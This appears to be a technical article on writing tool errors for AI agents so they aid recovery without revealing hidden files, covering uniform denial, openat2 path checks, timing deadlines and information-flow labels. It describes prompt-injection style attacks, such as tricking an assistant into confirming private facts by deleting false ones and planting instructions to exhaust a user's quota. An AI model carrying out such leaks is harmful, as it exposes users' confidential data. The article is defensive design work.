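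Agents are also more likely to finish a task when they recover from their errors. *When to Intervene?* (2026) examined 727 agent runs that contained errors. Agents completed the task in 60.0% of runs where they recovered from every error, and in 20.6% where they recovered from none. This is a correlation, and hard tasks could lower both recovery and completion. Woo and colleagues cite more direct evidence from an experiment in which feedback that named valid alternatives raised the number of tasks one model repaired from 14 to 36 out of 50.

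### What error detail changes

*MCP Error Messages Written for Developers Hurt the Most Capable Agents Most* (Xu and Wu, 2026) measures how error text affects whether agents recover from a failed tool call. Xu and Wu replayed tasks from a public test of tool use, made one call fail, and let the agent continue from the same point with different error texts. They used 168 scenarios and five OpenAI models, which could act only through the task's tools. The table gives the percentage of trials in which the agent recovered, for five of the seven types of failure.

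| Failure | "Operation failed." | Cause only | Cause and a named repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong unit or format | 83 | 79 | 82 |
| Missing resource | 98 | 98 | 97 |
| Expired login | 61 | 82 | 84 |
| Missing permission | 0 | 0 | 53 |
| Rate limit | 59 | 5 | 88 |

When the fault was in the agent's request, detail in the error message made almost no difference. The result for missing resources is probably too favourable, because the failed call contained an obviously wrong identifier, such as −999999, and the task named the right one. An assistant that misspells a client's name does not get these clues.

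When a call failed because a permission was missing, an error message that stated the cause helped agents no more than "Operation failed." Agents recovered only when the message suggested a repair, and more often when it named the login tool (53%) than when it said "Please re-authorize to continue" (28%). The scoring counts stopping to ask the user as a failure, although that may be the right response to a denial. Even so, the result suggests that telling an agent what to do next helps more than telling it why the call failed.

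A tool can suggest a next step without revealing whether a file exists if it suggests the same step either way. The agent must be able to take that step. When Xu and Wu added a terminal command to the expired-login error, average recovery fell from 82% to 45%, because the agents had no terminal and most gave up. For GPT-6 Astra, recovery fell from 75% to 6%.

The way an error reaches the model can also affect whether the model succeeds. Woo and colleagues built a layer that repeats a failed call's error in a new user message and adds a sentence of guidance. On ToolMaze, a test with deliberately broken tools, the layer raised success on visible errors by 14.2 percentage points for models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and by 10.5 points for models with 32 to 70 billion. The layer made no measurable difference on another test, Loud/Quiet.

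Such a layer could make an existence leak worse, because it adds guidance to a permission denial but leaves a missing-file error unchanged, making the two easier to tell apart. If the tool already returned the same error in both cases, the layer would treat them the same way.

### Uniform denial

The simplest remedy is to return the same response for a forbidden object and a missing one. The response doesn't have to be false. The law firm's tool could return this message in both cases:

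"No file with that name is available to you. It may not exist, or you may lack access. Don't create a replacement. If you expected to find it, call `request_access`."

This gives the assistant a next step and addresses the risk that it will recreate the Harlow agreement. Xu and Wu did not test a message that covers both possibilities, so its effect on agents is unknown.

The `request_access` tool should reply "request recorded" whether or not the file exists, so that it doesn't become an oracle itself, and pass the request to someone allowed to know whether the file exists. If Ben approves, he discloses the file deliberately. If he declines, Ana should learn no more than she would if the file didn't exist. One drawback is that people will receive requests for nonexistent files when an agent mistypes a name.

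Uniform denial hides only the difference between error messages. The tool still looks for the file, so the response time may differ, and a later command may reveal what the message hid.

### Refusing before any lookup

A tool that refuses a request before looking for the object also avoids the timing difference. It can explain the refusal precisely, because "`clients` is outside your allowed folders" is true whether or not the file exists. But whoever organises the data must arrange it so that the tool can determine from the request alone whether the policy allows it.

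Symbolic links complicate this, because an allowed name can lead to a forbidden place. Linux 5.6 added a system call, `openat2()`, that can check for this during path lookup. According to the Linux manual's *openat2(2)*, a program passes it a starting directory and a path, and the flag `RESOLVE_BENEATH` makes the call fail if any step of the lookup leaves that directory.

Suppose the firm's wrapper starts from `/srv/public` and asks for `old/harlow.txt`, where `old` is a link to `/srv/clients`. The kernel takes these steps:

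1. It finds `old` in `public` and reads the link's text.
2. The text starts with a slash, so following it would mean jumping to the top of the directory tree.
3. Because of the flag, the kernel returns EXDEV instead of jumping. It never looks for `clients` or `harlow.txt`.

A path can also leave the starting directory with `..`, which means the parent directory. In the Linux kernel source, the function that handles `..` first checks whether the lookup is at the starting directory. If so, it returns EXDEV before it fetches the parent. The error therefore doesn't depend on whether the Harlow file exists.

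The kernel's tests support this reading. Sarai's *resolve_test.c* expects EXDEV for a link to `/etc/passwd`, which exists on almost every Linux computer, and for paths through a link to `/cheeky`, which exists on almost none. It also expects EXDEV for a path that leaves the directory and comes back.

Another error, EAGAIN, can depend on activity outside the directory. After each `..` that appears to stay inside, the kernel checks whether any program has renamed a file or changed a mount since the lookup began, because an attacker could move a directory during the lookup and make `..` lead outside. The check covers the whole computer, so a request for `drafts/../notes.txt` could fail because another program was renaming files in `clients`.

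This error reveals that something is changing, but not which files exist. The commit that introduced the check, Linux kernel's *namei*, explains that busy file servers can trigger many such changes. It reports that a lookup still had about a 35% chance of succeeding on the first try while an attacker renamed files continuously. If attempts were independent, ten in a row would fail about 1% of the time, so the wrapper could hide most of these errors by retrying, although this would take longer.

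The wrapper could avoid EAGAIN from this check by rejecting any request that contains `..` and setting RESOLVE_NO_SYMLINKS, which refuses all symbolic links. According to the manual, this can break programs because links are widely used. RESOLVE_BENEATH doesn't stop a lookup from entering a mount inside `public`. If an administrator had mounted `clients` there, the wrapper would also need RESOLVE_NO_XDEV to keep the agent out.

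### Permitted-only views and narrower logins

A developer can also give the tool a view that contains only what the agent may see, as mount namespaces and unveil do for files. Lookups of anything outside the view then return an ordinary "not found", and a read can't reveal a hidden name even if a programmer forgets a check.

A view also keeps search results from revealing hidden matches. If the firm builds an index from Ana's matters alone, the counts and page numbers reflect only those matters. But the firm needs a separate index for each lawyer. If it has 200 lawyers and each may read 5% of the matters, these indexes hold ten times as many entries as a single shared one. A matter Ana loses access to stays in her index until the firm updates it. Even with a view, a new file can still collide with a hidden one.

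The pass-through wrapper calls the API with Ana's own rights, so it protects Ben's matters only as well as the API does and doesn't protect Ana's confidential matters from her assistant. A narrower login can protect both. If the firm gives the assistant its own account, with access to all of Ana's matters except Harlow, the API will treat Harlow like any other matter the account isn't allowed to read.

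The cost is administrative. Someone has to create the account, keep its rights in line with Ana's, and revoke it when she leaves.

### A fixed set of error codes

Many leaks come from errors that nobody wrote for the agent, such as a database's duplicate-key message. A wrapper can catch every error from the tool's existing code and replace it with one from a short list. It logs the original error for the people who run the tool and gives the agent an incident number that those people can use to find the log entry. The number is random because a sequential one would reveal how many other errors had occurred.

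With six possible codes and no other text, one response can reveal at most log₂ 6, or about 2.6 bits, apart from its timing and the incident number. The choice of code can still leak protected state. If the wrapper returns "internal error" when a hidden file is damaged and "unavailable" when it is missing, the agent can tell a damaged file from a missing one.

The main drawback is that neither the agent nor its user can diagnose an unexpected failure, so they have to wait for someone with access to the log. A tool can reduce this problem by still returning detailed codes for faults in the request. Anthropic's guidance gives input validation as an example of where to write a helpful error, and a validation error usually depends only on the request.

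### Deadlines and limits on probing

If the tool must look up an object before it refuses, it can hide the lookup time by sending every refusal at a fixed deadline instead of adding a random delay. If the firm sets a deadline of 50 ms, the wrapper sends each refusal exactly 50 ms after the request arrives, even if the lookup finished sooner. Successful results can go out at once because the agent is allowed to know that those files exist. An assistant that receives 40 refusals during a task waits two seconds for them in total.

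The wrapper also needs a rule for lookups that take longer than 50 ms. If it waits for them, late responses can reveal whether a hidden file exists. Suppose 1% of requests for hidden files run late, but only 0.1% of requests for missing ones. With the same error rates as in the earlier timing example, an observer could distinguish the two with roughly 1,050 requests for each name. The wrapper can instead abandon the lookup at 50 ms and send the usual refusal, but a permitted file on a slow disk will then sometimes appear unavailable.

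Even with a deadline, a lookup uses the processor and disk, so an observer might detect it by timing another request sent at the same moment.

A limit on refused requests slows down a search. If the wrapper allows 50 refusals a day, the earlier search through 10,000 names takes 200 days and yields about 4 bits a day. But the limit doesn't change what a single answer reveals, so an outsider who only wants to know about Harlow still needs just one request. The limit should apply to each user across all conversations, since otherwise a new conversation would reset it.

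The wrapper must count refusals for hidden and missing files equally. If it counted only hidden ones, the agent could work out which guesses were correct by noticing when it reached the limit. An attacker could also plant instructions in a document that make Ana's assistant use up her allowance, which would stop it from working.

The error for reaching a limit also needs careful wording. In Xu and Wu's experiment, agents recovered in 6% of trials when they received GitHub's "Wait before retrying." and in 88% when the message told them to wait a few seconds and named the call to repeat. The repeated call always succeeded immediately, so the test didn't include a real wait.

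### Errors for a tool that reads and creates files

These remedies can work together. Suppose the firm gives Ana's assistant a tool that reads and creates files. The assistant may read files in `public`, and may read and create files in `matters/ana`. The firm also has a shared folder, `intake`, where lawyers add a file for each prospective client. Ana may create files there but may read only her own.

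| Request | Error | What the error depends on |
|---|---|---|
| A name with a forbidden character | "Names may not contain `:`" | the request |
| Read or create in `clients` | "Outside your allowed folders: `public`, `matters/ana`, `intake`" | the request and the policy |
| Create in `public` | "`public` is read-only" | the request and the policy |
| Read `public/nots.txt`, which is missing | "Not found. Did you mean `notes.txt`?" | files the assistant may see |
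| Create a name already used in `matters/ana` | "Already exists. Read it or choose another name" | files the assistant may see |
| Read a missing or hidden file in `intake` | "Not available. It may not exist, or you may lack access. To ask, call `request_access`" | the request and the assistant's own files |

Only the last error is deliberately vague. The others can be as specific as Anthropic recommends, and can include a suggested file name, because they don't depend on hidden files. For reads in `intake`, the wrapper also returns the last error for unexpected faults, and sends that error at a fixed deadline.

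The table leaves out one case. Ben has already created `intake/harlow.txt`, which Ana can't see, and her assistant tries to create a file at the same path. An "already exists" error would reveal that Ben's file exists. Overwriting the file would destroy his work. Saving the new file as `harlow-2.txt` would also reveal that Ben's file exists, because the tool would have used `harlow.txt` if the name had been free.

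No choice of error message can solve this. Suppose the firm wants all of the following:

- file names in `intake` are unique
- creating a file never damages an existing one
- if a name is free, Ana can create a file under it and read it back at once
- Ana can't learn whether Ben has a file with that name

If Ben has no Harlow file, the third requirement means Ana's request succeeds and she can read her file back. The fourth requires that she see the same result if Ben does have one, and the second requires that his file survive. The folder then contains two files called `harlow.txt`, which breaks the first requirement.

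The firm therefore has to give something up, and unique names are usually the easiest choice. The tool can put every file that Ana creates in `intake/ana`, so her files never collide with Ben's. As with polyinstantiation in databases, the drawback is that nobody gets a warning when two lawyers add the same client.

If the firm needs that warning, it can delay creating the file. The tool replies "received" to every valid request and places the file in a queue. A staff member with permission to see all the files compares the names and decides whom to tell about a conflict. The assistant can't use the new file until this review is finished, but if the staff member reveals Ben's involvement, they do so deliberately.

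### Labels on errors and denials

Information-flow control offers a more general approach. It labels data according to who may receive it, and restricts any output that would send the data elsewhere. When a program combines data with different labels, the result takes the most restrictive one. The same rule can cover errors:

label(error) = the most restrictive label among everything the tool consulted to produce it.

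If a wrapper refuses `clients/harlow.txt` based on its name alone, the error depends only on the request and the policy, so the agent can usually share it with anyone. If the wrapper looks in `clients` first, both "denied" and "not found" should carry the folder's label. The agent could still read these errors and correct itself, but the system would restrict where it could send anything based on them. The proof of noninterference that Tallam and Miller recommend would need a rule like this to cover refused requests.

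*Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (Shim, Karim and colleagues, 2026) describes FlowSeal, which applies information-flow control to personal assistants. FlowSeal labels private records, the agent's context and the destinations of messages. Before the agent sends anything to an unknown recipient, a separate model compares the message with the protected records. This model returns only SAFE or BLOCKED, without explanation, to avoid leaking information about the records.

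FlowSeal then follows the terse verdict on each blocked result with advice for the agent to request access instead of retrying. It is meant to protect records from outsiders and doesn't hide their existence from the agent, which can call a function that lists their identifiers, categories and owners.

Labels attached to individual records don't protect the fact that a record is missing, because a missing record has no label. The message "We have no file on Mercer" doesn't come from any protected record, so a checker that compares messages with records might let it through. To restrict that fact, the system would have to label the whole collection, including the result of a search that finds nothing.

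An outsider can also learn from what the agent doesn't do. In one attack that Shim and colleagues tested, the attacker gives the agent a list of true and invented facts about someone and asks it to delete the false ones. The remaining entries are true, so the agent reveals them without writing anything secret. In a test with live Gmail and Notion accounts, this attack leaked 34.7% of private items under an earlier defence and none under FlowSeal. Similarly, if an outsider asked the agent to send several guesses in separate messages and FlowSeal blocked only the true ones, the outsider could identify those from the missing messages.

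*Securing MCP-based Agent Workflows* (Ntousakis, 2026) takes a coarser approach. Its system, SAMOS, labels each tool by whether it reads or writes confidential data. A gateway between the agent and its tools tracks the confidentiality of the session and blocks calls that would break the policy. A label on the whole tool could cover its errors as well as its results, but the paper doesn't specify whether a failed or blocked call changes the session's label.

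He discusses a tool that can read both public and private code repositories, where the gateway has to find out which type the agent has requested. The tool could report whether the repository is public or private when it responds. If the gateway then blocked private repositories but passed on "not found" for missing ones, it would again reveal which private repositories exist.

Ntousakis's other option is to provide separate tools, `get_public_file` and `get_private_file`. The gateway can refuse every call to the private tool without looking for the repository, so the refusal reveals nothing about the repository. The public tool must still give the same answer for a private repository as for a missing one. Ntousakis notes that this design relies on the agent to choose the right tool.
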